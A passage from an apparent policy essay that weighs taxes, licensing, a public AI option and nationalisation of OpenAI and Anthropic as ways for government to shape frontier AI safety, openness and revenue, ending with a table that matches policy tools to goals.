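An energy tax on data centres could match the income from OpenAI's offer. A 5% annual payout on a $42.6 billion stake would be about $2.1 billion. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million. Raising $2.1 billion would take about 24 such data centres. The revenue would not depend on any company's share price.

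Taxes would do little for safety practice or publication. An energy tax would even make safety testing slightly more expensive, since tests use computing power. A token tax might favour open weights, because the government would struggle to count tokens when people run models on their own computers.

Licensing or mandatory testing would affect safety and releases much more directly than a government stake would. A law could require tests before launch, tell companies what to publish and give officials a deadline. It would cover every developer, including Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit, whose shares the government can't buy separately from the parent company's. Companies could also challenge a refusal in court more easily than they could challenge a shareholder's veto.

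Small developers might struggle with the cost of a licence, and a rule that required companies to control a model after release would effectively ban open weights. Licensing would also be exposed to politics, because a commission that issued binding licences would clearly use executive power, so under Trump v. Slaughter the president could probably dismiss its members. No law can make up for a lack of good tests. Even so, licensing is better than ownership for controlling safety, because the officials who judged a model would have no shares in it and would have to apply published rules.

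### A public option

Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to influence companies through an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run models under democratic control, alongside private ones. Private developers would have to match or beat the public model to win customers, much as private insurers would have to compete with a public health plan. Their main example is Switzerland's Apertus.

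Such a model could be very open, as Apertus is. Its effect on private companies is less certain. Competition works only if customers are willing to switch, and a programmer who needs the most capable model won't choose one that is years behind. Keeping up would be very expensive. The $122 billion OpenAI announced in its last funding round equals about three-fifths of the roughly $200 billion research portfolio that Congress oversees.

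A public model could still be useful without matching frontier models. Schools and public agencies could use it for routine work and then demand that private suppliers disclose as much as its developers do. That would improve transparency more than frontier safety, because the public model would not compete at the frontier. If it did reach the frontier, its developers would also have to decide whether to publish weights that could help an attacker.

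### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that frontier AI may never be a good private business. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. The best ones are similar, which keeps prices down, and free competitors are only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them.

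One proposal would split each frontier AI company in two. A public body like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would develop the models. The data centres would operate like public utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and the government would not rescue investors or executives. Its proponents expect the resulting models to be open and transparent, and the combined effort to waste less energy on competing training runs.

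Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed in November, so markets have not rejected it so far. Even if its shares became worth little, the company could keep operating, and if it went bankrupt, a buyer could take over its models and staff. If free models are only a few months behind, the public would also lose less from a collapse than claimed. The best reply is that the researchers matter more than any one model, but they are also the people most likely to leave for better pay.

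The harder problem is who would control the new laboratories. In June the same writers warned that public ownership would entangle the government with corporate profits. Full nationalisation would remove much of that conflict by removing private shareholders. But a government that needed the models for its army or spies would have other reasons to hide their faults, as the Department of Energy did at Rocky Flats. American national laboratories do a great deal of secret weapons work as well as open science. The president could order Anthropic's successor to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and no private company would be left to challenge the order in court. Congress could write such limits into law before a takeover, though it would have little time during a market crash.

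### Matching terms to goals

| Goal | What serves it | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Taxes; a larger stake, with or without votes | A low cap; a golden share that pays nothing |
| Safety control | Mandatory testing; a golden share over named decisions; an observer who can brief the safety agency | Non-voting shares alone; a large stake that loses value when a model is delayed |
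| Openness about safety | A duty to publish results; published reasons; redactions decided by an outside evaluator | Confidentiality terms for directors and observers; private requests |
| Open weights and published research | Publicly run models; a low cap on stakes in closed developers | A veto over publishing weights; licences that require control after release |
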